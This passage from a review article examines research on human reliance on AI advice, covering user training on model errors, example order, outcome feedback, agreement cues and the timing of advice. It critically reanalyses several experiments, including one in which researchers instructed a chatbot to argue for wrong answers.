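Training can instead teach people which questions a model gets wrong. This has had some success with older systems. *Knowing About Knowing* cites a 2021 experiment in which a brief lesson on how a model's accuracy varies with the data reduced over-reliance on unfamiliar cases. For language models, researchers have tried to automate the lesson. They group similar questions, find the groups in which the model often errs, describe what those questions have in common and teach the descriptions to users. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that this has not fully succeeded in reducing over-reliance.

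One possible reason was that the model had no patterns of failure large enough to be worth teaching, but Stringham and colleagues found such patterns in the two datasets they examined. The methods for discovering patterns automatically gave mixed results, so the lessons users received may have been poor. Stringham and colleagues also propose testing whether users can predict when the model is likely to err. This would distinguish users who fail to learn the pattern from those who learn it but don't act on it, which a measure of reliance alone can't do.

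### The order of examples in training

The workshop gave every class the same activities in the same order. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether order matters. Its 234 participants read hotel reviews and judged whether each was written by a real guest or by someone who had never stayed there. They answered once, saw a text classifier's prediction, and then answered again. The classifier was a version of BERT, a language model from 2018 that is very small by today's standards. The interface coloured the ten words that had most influenced the prediction.

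Participants made ten decisions, worked through eight training reviews, then made ten more decisions. The classifier's advice was right eight times in each set of ten. The training was a debugging task in which participants recoloured any words they thought the classifier had misjudged and marked its verdict as right or wrong. For example, the classifier might have treated the word "hotel", which is normally neutral, as a sign of deception. After each review, participants learned whether the verdict had been right and which words they should have changed.

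He and colleagues wanted people to learn that the verdict can be wrong and that the coloured words do not always help. They therefore chose two reviews of each of four kinds:

| Classifier's verdict | Did the coloured words help people find the answer? | Place in good-to-bad order | Place in bad-to-good order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 1st and 2nd | 7th and 8th |
| Right | No | 3rd and 4th | 5th and 6th |
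| Wrong | Yes | 5th and 6th | 3rd and 4th |
| Wrong | No | 7th and 8th | 1st and 2nd |

Sixty people went through the reviews from good to bad, 58 from bad to good, and 59 in random order. The remaining 57 were controls, who judged the same eight reviews as ordinary decisions and got no feedback.

The researchers had predicted that order would affect appropriate reliance. They found no significant difference among the four groups in reliance over the last ten decisions or in how much reliance had changed since the first ten. Because the comparison included the controls, it also provides no firm evidence that the training changed reliance.

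He and colleagues nevertheless suggest that seeing the classifier's weaknesses early made people rely on it too little, and they advise designers of training to avoid a bad first impression. They cite the bad-to-good group, whose RAIR (the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the advice was right) fell from 0.43 to 0.29 and whose accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.63. The fall in RAIR was significant on only one of the two tests they used.

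The falls were smaller in the other two training groups, but the reason seems to be where those groups started. The paper gives averages for all three training groups together, and from these it is possible to work out roughly what happened in the other two:

| Measure | Bad-to-good group, before and after | Other two training groups, before and after (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.43 to 0.29 | 0.36 to 0.30 |
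| Switch fraction | 0.39 to 0.29 | 0.32 to 0.28 |
| Accuracy | 0.68 to 0.63 | 0.67 to 0.63 |

After training, the groups were practically the same. The bad-to-good group stood out because it had relied more on the advice before training, when everyone had been doing the same thing. That difference can only be chance, and chance differences tend to shrink when researchers measure again. This is regression to the mean again, so the order of the examples can explain very little.

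He and colleagues also counted the people who did about as well as the classifier or better in the last ten decisions, leaving out anyone who had agreed with it every time. There were 14 in the good-to-bad group, nine in the random group, nine in the bad-to-good group and 11 among the controls. They describe this as partial support for an effect of order, but the support is very weak. Fourteen out of 60 is 23% and nine out of 58 is 16%, a gap that would often arise by chance in groups of this size. The controls, who had no training, did better than two of the three trained groups.

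Other results also give no clear reason to prefer the good-to-bad order. Participants in that group became more confident in their decisions after training, while confidence dipped in the other two training groups and soon recovered. But the good-to-bad group also became worse at estimating how many of its own final answers were right, so its extra confidence was not much of an advantage.

If the training did lower reliance, the mix of examples is a more likely cause than their order. The classifier was right on eight in ten of the real decisions but on only four of the eight training reviews. The Bayesian user from the earlier sections would estimate its accuracy at 0.50 after the training, whatever the order. Real participants underrated the classifier from the start, guessing that it had been right on about six of the first ten decisions. Eight examples with a 50% failure rate gave them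 no reason to raise that estimate, and it stayed near six after the training, averaging 6.0 in the random group, 6.1 in the good-to-bad group and 5.6 in the bad-to-good group.

People need to see many errors to learn to recognize them, but training full of errors makes a system that is usually right seem less reliable than it is. Reordering the examples does not solve this problem. Telling people how often the system fails in normal use or adding more correct examples might.

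Order could still matter. He and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a moderate effect, so they could have missed a small one. Opposite effects could also have cancelled out. The good-to-bad group had just seen four wrong verdicts in a row when it returned to the real decisions, so a recency effect would have lowered its reliance. A primacy effect would have lowered reliance in the bad-to-good group. If some people gave most weight to the first examples and others to the last, the averages would look much as they did.

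The study is also weak evidence on whether order helps people reject wrong advice. Each set of ten contained two wrong verdicts, so a participant's RSR was again based on two decisions at most. In the bad-to-good group, RSR barely changed, from 0.59 to 0.61. The Berlin experiments suggest that experience of failure should help people reject wrong advice, and a test with more wrong advice after the training could show whether the timing of the failures matters.

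### What people did before the aid arrived

Besides seeing training examples, people may have done the task unaided or got used to a different tool before they receive advice. Two experiments published in 2020 examined both situations with engineering students in Israel. The aid was a written formula that the students had to work out themselves, not an AI system.

The students played a retailer in a computer game. Each simulated day, they decided how much beer to order from a wholesaler, knowing it would take four days to arrive. They paid for unsold stock and, at twice the rate, for customer orders they could not fill. They played two sessions of 30 days each, and the researchers measured reliance in the second session by how far each day's order was from the amount the formula recommended.

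In the first experiment, with 73 students, the formula was laborious to use. Orders differed from the formula's by an average of 4.2 units among students who had it from the start, 8.5 among those who received it only for the second session, and 14.0 among those who never had it. The researchers concluded that hands-on experience had made students less willing to adopt the formula, perhaps because they had seen that they could manage without it.

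The figures do not fully support that conclusion. Students who had the formula from the start were significantly closer to it than students who never had it, while students who received it late were not significantly closer than those who never had it. But the difference that matters, between receiving it early and receiving it late, was not significant (p = .3). Even a clear difference could have been due to practice as well as timing, since the students who had the formula from the start had also used it for 30 days. Departing from the formula was not necessarily a mistake either, because the students who had it throughout had lower costs than they would have had by following it exactly.

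The second experiment, with 91 students, used a simpler formula in the second session. From the fifth day onwards, this formula was just the average of the last three days' customer orders. Some students had used the laborious formula in the first session, and the researchers expected the simple one to seem attractive by contrast. But these students' orders were further from the simple formula, differing from it by 13.5 units, compared with 4.4 among students who had played the first session with no aid. The difference was again not significant (p = .13), and individual students who had used the laborious formula varied so much that a few of them may have produced most of it.

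If the gap is real, it probably arose because students who had learned the laborious formula kept using it, and had little to do with distrust of algorithms. The researchers attribute this persistence to the sunk cost effect, in which people stick with something because they have already invested in it. Using the laborious formula took more arithmetic but did not worsen their results in the game. Both groups averaged 29.8 units of currency a day, against 39.6 for students with no formula.

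## When does feedback correct users' reliance?

People can adjust their reliance sensibly only if they can tell how often the advice is right. The most direct way is through *outcome feedback*, where they learn the correct answer after a decision. In recent experiments with chatbots, people who received feedback followed an assistant with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. People without feedback followed both about equally often, even when one had been wrong every time. But users can't tell from an adviser's record whether its next piece of advice is right.

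### What users can learn from agreement

Without feedback, users can still compare the advice with their own opinion. On a question with two possible answers, the user and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, then:

Agreement = (user's accuracy × AI's accuracy) + (user's error rate × AI's error rate)

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with an AI that is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an AI that is right 60% of the time |
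|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 46% |

Users who know the subject can learn a lot about how good an AI is from whether it agrees with them. Users who are guessing learn nothing from agreement, and those with mistaken ideas about the subject will judge the better AI to be the worse one. Agreement also misleads users when they and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

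In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people use agreement in this way. In their first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event had wanted to see their date again. The workers answered, saw a simulated machine learning model's prediction, and answered again, but never learned the real outcome. People in a pilot study had felt sure of their answers on the first 20 cases and had mostly given the same answer. Three versions of the model were each right on 14 of these 20 cases, but they agreed with the majority answer on 8, 14 and 20 cases respectively.

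All three versions then made identical predictions on ten less clear-cut cases. Participants who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation (p = .004). They also thought the model was more accurate, although it had agreed with them more only because it made more of the same mistakes. They relied on it more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so agreement increased reliance without helping people choose when to follow the model.

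In a second experiment, 466 participants learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. The reported accuracy affected how often people switched, while past agreement had no significant overall effect. Lu and Yin conclude that people stop using agreement as a guide once they know how well the model has done. That is plausible, but the second experiment was also a weaker test of agreement, because it compared models that agreed with the majority on 50% and 80% of cases, while the clear difference in the first experiment was between 40% and 100%.

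In a third experiment, again without feedback, disagreeing with the model on cases people felt sure about lowered their reliance only if they had also felt sure about the cases on which they agreed with it. This suggests that people do not simply count how often they agree with the model.

### Five conversations with a chatbot

Lu and Yin held the model's accuracy constant and varied how often it agreed with people. Jones, Wong and colleagues (November 2026) did the reverse in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five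 minutes each, and answered again.

In the first three experiments, the adviser was usually GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful version always argued for the correct answer and an unhelpful version always argued for the wrong one. The fifth conversation tested how far people would follow the adviser after the first four.

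The third experiment provides the best evidence on feedback, because the researchers randomly assigned 420 American students to receive it or not. Each student's last question was the one they had already answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. Some students talked with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

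| Adviser's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, without feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, students who had talked to the helpful adviser followed it about three times as often as students who had talked to the unhelpful one. Without feedback, slightly more students followed the unhelpful adviser, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .351). The adviser's record had a different effect with feedback than without it, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001).

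The adviser's record also mattered when students saw only hints, although conversations persuaded many more people overall. Students could therefore learn whether the adviser's answers tended to be right or wrong without building a rapport with it.

Everyone who followed the adviser on the last question ended up with a wrong answer, so the 67% figure is not a success for feedback. RSR is the share of correct first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong. Students with feedback had an RSR of 0.33 after the adviser had a good record and 0.79 after it had a bad one. Without feedback, the scores were 0.62 and 0.52. Feedback helped students resist wrong advice from an adviser that was usually wrong, but it made them more likely to accept a rare error from one that was usually right. Trusting an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable, but to rely on it appropriately, people also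 need some way to judge the particular answer.

### Why errors went unpunished without feedback

The design removed the clue that Lu and Yin's participants had used, which was whether the adviser agreed with them. In the first four conversations, every version of the adviser agreed with the student's original answer twice and disagreed twice. The students had felt sure of all four answers, but only two were right. If they judged the adviser by their own answers, the helpful and unhelpful versions would each have seemed right about half the time. Jones and colleagues accept that this may have prevented students from learning through agreement. In ordinary use, people who know a subject well would be better able to judge an adviser this way.

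Even without feedback, students were less likely to be persuaded by false claims than by true ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet many students who resisted a false claim trusted the adviser just as much on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

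Their second experiment, in which none of the 128 students received feedback, supports the same conclusion. Students rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet on the last question, about which they had felt very unsure, 89% followed the unhelpful adviser and 90% followed the helpful one. The ratings alone would have suggested that students had learned to be careful.

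Even feedback did not always make people wary enough. In the first experiment, all 123 students received feedback and again ended with a question they felt unsure about. After seeing the adviser get all four answers wrong, 61% still followed it, compared with 95% after four right answers. Jones and colleagues calculated that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance. An adviser that is always wrong on two-option questions is useful, since the other answer must be right, but few students seem to have used it that way.

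These conditions were demanding because the model deliberately argued for falsehoods, participants earned no money for correct answers, and they had only five short conversations with it. Users might more easily notice the errors of an assistant that isn't trying to mislead them. But participants got immediate feedback from a source they had no reason to doubt, which is better than most users can expect.

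### A track record is not an order

In these experiments, the groups differed in how many correct answers they had seen, so the results reflect track record and not order alone. The Bayesian user from the earlier sections would also rely more on the helpful adviser, estimating its accuracy at 0.83 after four right answers and the unhelpful adviser's at 0.17 after four wrong ones.

Jones and colleagues have published data that would allow a small test of order. Their first and fourth experiments included a mixed adviser that was right in two of the first four conversations. Because the questions came in random order, some people encountered both errors at the start and others encountered both just before the last question. Jones and colleagues did not compare these groups, and the comparison would be imprecise, since only 44 students in the first experiment had the mixed adviser.

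The results without feedback suggest that an order effect requires users to notice the errors. If replacing four right answers with four wrong ones makes no detectable difference to reliance, moving one error from the first conversation to the fourth is unlikely to make much difference either. People without feedback may miss errors, as the novices in the insect experiment probably did, so feedback can create an order effect as well as correct reliance.

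### Does good feedback raise reliance?

Jones and colleagues conclude that people rely heavily on chatbots at first, then lose trust rather than gain it. In the first experiment, the share of disagreeing participants whom the unhelpful adviser persuaded fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. The mixed adviser's success rate fell from 77% to 54%, while the helpful adviser's rose from 80% to 95%. In the second experiment, success rates did not change systematically without feedback.

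The fourth experiment tested the idea more directly with 263 decision-makers, all of whom received feedback. Some talked to GPT-5 and the rest to a participant whom the researchers had told which answer to defend. In the first conversation, before it had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, but the increase was not significant. The human advisers persuaded 50% at first and 51% after four correct answers.

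The evidence that reliance fell after errors is stronger than the evidence that it did not rise after successes. The adviser's success rate started at 83%, which left little room for it to rise. That figure was also inflated, because the adviser argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the last. When Jones and colleagues used a starting point without this imbalance, GPT-5's success rate rose from 74% to 90% (p = .041), although a different correction left the increase uncertain (p = .098). In the third experiment, where students were sure of their answers and harder to persuade, feedback on a good record was associated with a much higher success rate (67% against 38%). Feedback on a good record may raise reliance mainly when people would otherwise trust themselves.

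People in these studies also started with high expectations of the chatbots. The same feedback could have a different effect on users who begin by distrusting a system, because they have more room to gain trust.

### Learning from one forecast to the next

Feedback raised average reliance in an experiment with a less persuasive system. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2021), 1,511 people estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating. They first judged every couple without help, then revised their estimates with forecasts from a real machine learning model that was right about 79% of the time. After each revised estimate, some participants learned whether the couple had matched. The researchers also varied whether people saw a chart of the factors behind the forecasts.

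Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both samples. The charts had no reliable effect, and feedback had about the same effect with or without them. But feedback improved accuracy by only about 0.16 standard deviations in one sample, and not significantly in the other.

One reason may be that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. The share of estimates that went past the AI's forecast rose from 8.5% to 21.3%. For example, someone might first estimate 40%, see an AI forecast of 60%, and settle on 75%. The share that moved away from the forecast rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. These two reactions can offset each other in an average, and capping the weight of advice at 0 and 1, as Logg and colleagues did, would have obscured how far people went past the forecast or away from it.

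The outcomes may have encouraged this. A couple either matched or did not, so the feedback was always 0% or 100%, even when the model had forecast 60%. People who saw a couple match after a 60% forecast may have decided that they should have given a higher estimate, even if 60% was sensible.

Ahn and colleagues also found that, among people who received feedback, those who relied more on the AI for one couple tended to rely on it more for the next. But if following the AI had made their estimate worse, they relied on it less for the next couple and made larger errors. Neither change in reliance appeared among people without feedback, who could not know when the advice had made their estimates worse.

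The researchers interpret the first pattern as trust growing over time. The pattern shows only that reliance on the advice for one couple predicted reliance on it for the next, which could happen even if average reliance stayed flat. The reaction to harmful advice is more informative, and is consistent with users giving a lot of weight to the latest outcome. But the analysis covered only the next decision, so it does not show whether harmful advice had a longer-lasting effect when it came early. The analysis was also exploratory, and people chose how far to follow the advice, so those who had been hurt by it may have differed from the others.

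*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence that early outcomes affect reliance in a longer game. People played rock-paper-scissors in sets of 50 rounds with advice from a learning algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's choices. After each round, they could see how their own first choice and the recommended choice would each have turned out. They often used the advice too little, particularly after early errors, and relied on it more after early successes. Rejecting the advice once also made people more likely to reject it again.

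The hot stove effect, in which people stop gathering evidence after a bad start, cannot easily explain this, because players saw how well the advice would have worked even when they rejected it. But the researchers did not assign the early errors at random. The algorithm may have made more of them against opponents who were hard to predict, and players facing those opponents had good reason to expect less from the algorithm.

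### Comparing the algorithm with oneself

An AI that is right 70% of the time is worth following for someone who would be right 52% of the time alone, but not for someone who would be right 95%. Users therefore need to know their own accuracy as well as the AI's. An Australian team studied this comparison in a series of experiments with students, published in 2022. The students always knew that the simulated algorithm was right 70% of the time.

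In one experiment, 162 students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. Some displays were easy, and others were so hard that students did little better than guessing. They could ask for the algorithm's recommendation on any display, but had to wait one second for it. The best strategy was to ignore it on the easy displays and follow it on all the hard ones.

All the students practised on easy dot displays and were told after each answer whether it was right. Half then practised on hard displays too, where they were right 53% of the time. In the main task, this half asked for help on 40% of the hard displays, compared with 30% for the others. Both groups asked for help on 8% of the easy displays. The extra practice did not make students better at judging the dots, so it probably worked by showing them how badly they did alone.

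Showing students a summary of their own accuracy after every 80 displays had no overall effect on requests. Among students who had practised only on easy displays, requests were less frequent with the summaries than without them (15% against 24% over all displays). The researchers suggest that these students used the summaries to track their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, the same feedback could have opposite effects depending on the comparison people make. Overall, students were right on 61% of the hard displays, while always following the algorithm would have made them right on about 70%.

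In a 1986 experiment, participants judged from report cards which students had earned honours, and were given a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Most departed from the rule and did worse as a result, and they departed from it more when they received feedback. People may look for a better rule each time an imperfect one fails, even when none is available.

The Australian team's last experiment, with 67 students, added the algorithm's score to the summaries and tested a hint that the best strategy was to use the algorithm on every hard display. The researchers conclude from the whole series that more chances to learn about an algorithm increase reliance on it, but also lead people to experiment and to check its recommendations. More information therefore does not guarantee that people settle on the best strategy.

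### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

*Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied how people's confidence in an AI and in themselves develops and affects whether they take advice. According to Gill and colleagues, the paper emphasises self-confidence and shows that both kinds of confidence fall after inaccurate advice. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people solved chess puzzles with an AI's help. At the twentieth puzzle, the AI's performance improved in half the conditions and worsened in the other half.

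Users who lose confidence in the AI have a reason to rely on it less, but if they also lose confidence in themselves, they have a reason to rely on it more. Someone who has followed bad advice and blames their own judgment might therefore keep using a poor system.

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues, published in February 2026, lets us compare the two forces. In each round, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the simulated assistant answer. The researchers predicted that choice from people's latest ratings of the assistant's accuracy and of their own ability.

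When both ratings were considered together, people had 21% higher odds of letting the AI answer if they rated it 10 points higher out of 100, and 14% lower odds if their self-confidence was 10 points higher. If both ratings fell by 10 points after a piece of bad advice, the odds of using the AI would fall by only about 4%, because the two changes would almost cancel out. This assumes that differences between ratings translate into changes in behaviour, which the experiment did not test directly.

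Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI are the main influence on whether people use it. However, their estimated effects per point for belief in the AI and self-confidence are close, and each is uncertain, so belief in the AI has only a small advantage. The 2022 chess study's emphasis on self-confidence does not necessarily contradict this. Chess players may have a firmer sense of their own ability than people planning an unfamiliar trip, and deciding whether to accept a particular move is different from handing over a question before seeing the AI's answer.

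Feedback about an AI may also affect users' confidence in their own judgment. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, when people learned that the model had been right on 80% of cases, those who had often disagreed with it relied on it slightly more than those who had usually agreed, though the difference was not significant (p = .166). Lu and Yin suggest that people who had disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves.

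### Before use, after every decision or at the end?

None of the experiments compared groups that received the same feedback at different times. Jones, Ahn, Gill and Biswas and their colleagues gave feedback after every decision. Lu and Yin gave a single summary after 20 decisions, and the Australian team gave summaries after every 80. Because the experiments also differed in their tasks, systems and feedback content, comparing their effect sizes would not show which timing works best.

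Some evidence supports giving feedback before use. Practice on the hard dot displays made students ask for help more often where they needed it, but these students also had twice as much practice as the other group. The debugging exercise in the last section gave feedback on every training example and had no detectable effect on later reliance. A simpler approach is to state a system's accuracy in advance. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, compared several kinds of information about a model. According to Ahn and colleagues, the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected trust more than the model's confidence in its predictions did.

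Feedback given only at the end of a study cannot change decisions that participants have already made, so testing its effect on reliance requires a later session. Jones and colleagues gave all participants, including those who had received no earlier feedback, a full list of correct answers during the final debriefing. Nobody measured whether the participants relied on a chatbot differently afterwards.

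The timing of feedback is likely to matter for order effects because a user who gets feedback after every decision can give too much weight to the first or last outcomes. A summary such as "right on 14 of 20" is the same whenever the errors occurred, so it could correct an impression distorted by a bad start, much as Lu and Yin's summary seems to have replaced impressions based on agreement. A direct test would show people advice with early or late errors, give some of them feedback after each decision and others only the total, and then compare their reliance on identical decisions.

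Summaries of a model's accuracy don't show which kinds of case it gets wrong, so someone who knows that a model is right 70% of the time may still follow it on the cases where it fails. Feedback on each decision contains that information, but users need enough examples to find the pattern.

Outside the laboratory, users' own decisions can determine what feedback they get. As Lu and Yin point out, a college that turns an applicant down never learns how that applicant would have done. An admissions officer who follows a model's advice to reject good applicants may therefore go on trusting the model without ever learning about those mistakes.

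## Should users decide before they see the AI's advice?

Feedback can only improve later decisions, but a designer can try to improve the current one by changing when the advice appears. Many researchers have hoped that users who answer before seeing the advice will catch more of the AI's mistakes. Some experiments support this, but in two published in 2026, people ended up agreeing with more wrong advice after answering first. Answering first can also make people reject correct advice, so whether it improves accuracy depends partly on how often the AI is right.

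### Three ways to time the advice

Suppose a doctor examines an X-ray with a program that marks possible fractures. In the simplest arrangement, the marks are already on the image when it opens, and the doctor gives one answer. In the second, the doctor studies a clean image and records a diagnosis before the marks appear, then keeps or changes it. In the third, the doctor also starts with a clean image but doesn't have to record a diagnosis before seeing the marks, which appear on request or after a delay.

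If the program's marks are visible from the start, they can anchor the doctor, who may look only at the marked areas or look for signs that the program is right. A doctor who has already recorded a diagnosis has an independent opinion to compare with the advice, and a reason to look again if the two disagree.

But users can also anchor on their own first answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) list reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision, including the sunk cost effect and confirmation bias. They also cite research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even though reversing had improved the result. Professional pride may make reversing harder still. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors, argues that late advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten senior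 experts' sense of who they are.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice should help users when they are right and the AI is wrong, and harm them when the reverse is true. When both make the same mistake, the AI's agreement gives users no reason to reconsider.

An opinion can weaken the effect of later advice even if the person never states it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, used clips from *Golden Balls*, a television game in which two contestants secretly choose whether to split a prize or try to steal all of it. Almost all contestants promise to split, but 46% steal. Participants watched 20 clips and predicted what each contestant would do. On four clips, some participants saw a flag showing that an algorithm had rated the contestant very likely to steal or very likely to split.

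When people saw the flag before the clip, the gap between their predictions for the two kinds of flagged contestant grew more than fivefold, and their accuracy rose significantly. A flag shown after the clip had a significantly weaker effect on predictions and no significant effect on accuracy. Everyone had seen the same clip and the same flag before answering, so the difference was a primacy effect, in which information has more influence when it comes first. People who watched the clip first rated the algorithm just as accurate as the others did, but they were more confident in their own ability.

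### The first experiments

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs meant to make people think before accepting advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two designs showed its advice with the photograph. The other three required people to answer first, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

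When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. In the other three designs combined, people followed the wrong advice 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI found it on 49% of the same questions, so the three designs prevented less than half of the accuracy loss caused by wrong advice. These designs did not differ significantly from one another, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of answering before seeing the advice.

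Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 56% with immediate advice and 57% with the other designs. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the improvement on those should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five percentage points, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient on about 72% of those questions with immediate advice and 67% with the other designs. Buçinca and colleagues emphasise the fall in over-reliance, but people seem to have lost almost as much accuracy by using correct advice less.

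Fogliato and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off among professionals. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from neural networks that their employer was considering using. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and the other eight saw it only after recording provisional diagnoses.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its advice from the start agreed with it in 71% of diagnoses, against 65% for those who answered first. The difference came mostly from findings that were not urgent. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists examined these more carefully whatever the AI showed. On findings that experts usually agree about, radiologists who answered first were right slightly less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and more often when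 it was wrong (66% against 62%). With so few radiologists, either of these differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

Radiologists who had recorded a diagnosis hardly ever changed it, so they benefited very little from the AI's advice. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, equivalent to about 5% of their disagreements with the AI. Some of this resistance was justified, since only about half of the AI's flags were correct.

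### Matching faces

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested several arrangements with a much more accurate system. People living in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a 2015 face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people sometimes saw the AI's verdict with the photographs and sometimes had to press a key to see it. When they had the choice, they asked for it on only 26.5% of the pairs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. When the AI was right, having to ask lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 13% (p = .049), a form of under-reliance in which people miss good advice because they don't look at it. When the AI was wrong, people did somewhat better if they had to ask, but the difference was not significant.

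When people did ask for the verdict, they followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. In another experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict but sometimes had to ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. Those who asked for the score followed the verdict less often. Kokje and colleagues infer that people asked for the verdict when they were undecided and for the score when they already doubted the verdict.

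In the last experiment, 86 people had to answer before seeing the AI's verdict. They then saw it only if it contradicted their answer, and they could change their minds. In another part of the session, the same people saw the verdict with the photographs. The table gives their errors as a share of all decisions.

| Type of error | Verdict shown with the photographs | Verdict shown after a conflicting first answer |
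|---|---|---|
| AI right, user wrong | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| AI wrong, user followed the verdict shown | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| AI wrong, user had already made the same mistake and saw no verdict | Does not apply | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

In the last of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, people rejected less correct advice when they answered before seeing it, but they also agreed with more of the AI's mistakes (2.82% of all decisions, against 2.12% when they did not answer first). Both differences were significant when the researchers analysed accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice, although total accuracy did not differ significantly. These results are nearly the reverse of the conclusion the researchers draw from their experiments as a whole, that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

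Over-reliance appears to fall, from 2.12% to 0.90%, only if the count leaves out the mistakes that people had made before seeing any advice. When the verdict appeared with the photographs, some people would also have made the same mistake unaided, but those cases can't be identified without a recorded first answer. The comparison is therefore uneven, because the hardest pairs are removed from only one condition. Comparing final answers avoids this problem.

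The result for wrong verdicts still needs caution. Each person saw only three wrong verdicts in each arrangement, and the whole experiment contained nine, so a few unusual pairs of faces could have strongly affected the result.

Participants were fairly good at choosing when to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 59% of the time if it was right and kept their answer 84% of the time if it was wrong. This raised their accuracy from about 88% to 93.2%, slightly above the AI's own. They also switched far more readily than the radiologists had, but the tasks are too different to tell whether expertise, the AI's accuracy or something else explains this.

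### Predicting who will drop out

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Not All Trust is the Same*, published in March. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73%. 152 people saw its prediction immediately, and the other 146 saw it after giving a first answer of their own. About half of each group also saw an explanation that listed the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction.

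People who answered before seeing the AI's advice were significantly more likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong (β = 0.46, p = .001), with odds about 58% higher. This is less favourable than the paper's abstract suggests, which reports no evidence that answering first reduces over-reliance. Those who answered first also agreed with the AI slightly more often overall, though this difference fell just short of significance (p = .06).

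Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. But these people may instead have stuck to their own mistakes. Each case had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong on one of the four cases the AI got wrong agreed with it, whether or not the advice influenced them. People's first answers were right only 67% of the time, so there were many mistakes the AI could have confirmed. Counting how many of the wrong final answers came from people switching away from a correct first answer would show which explanation is better. Everyone also saw the same four wrong predictions, so the effect might be different with other cases.

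Among people who saw explanations, trust averaged 3.34 out of 5 for those who answered before seeing the AI's advice and 3.09 for those who didn't. Among people who saw no explanations, the averages were 3.20 and 3.25. Answering first was also associated with higher trust among people who felt they knew the subject at least adequately, and with lower trust among those who felt they didn't. Neither explanations nor self-rated knowledge had a significant effect on over-reliance.

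*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) describes a large online experiment on detecting deepfakes, in which advice improved people's accuracy equally whether they saw it while making their decision or after an initial evaluation. How readily people agreed with the advice depended on their trust in the AI, which changed as they compared its performance with their expectations.

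### Doctors and chatbots

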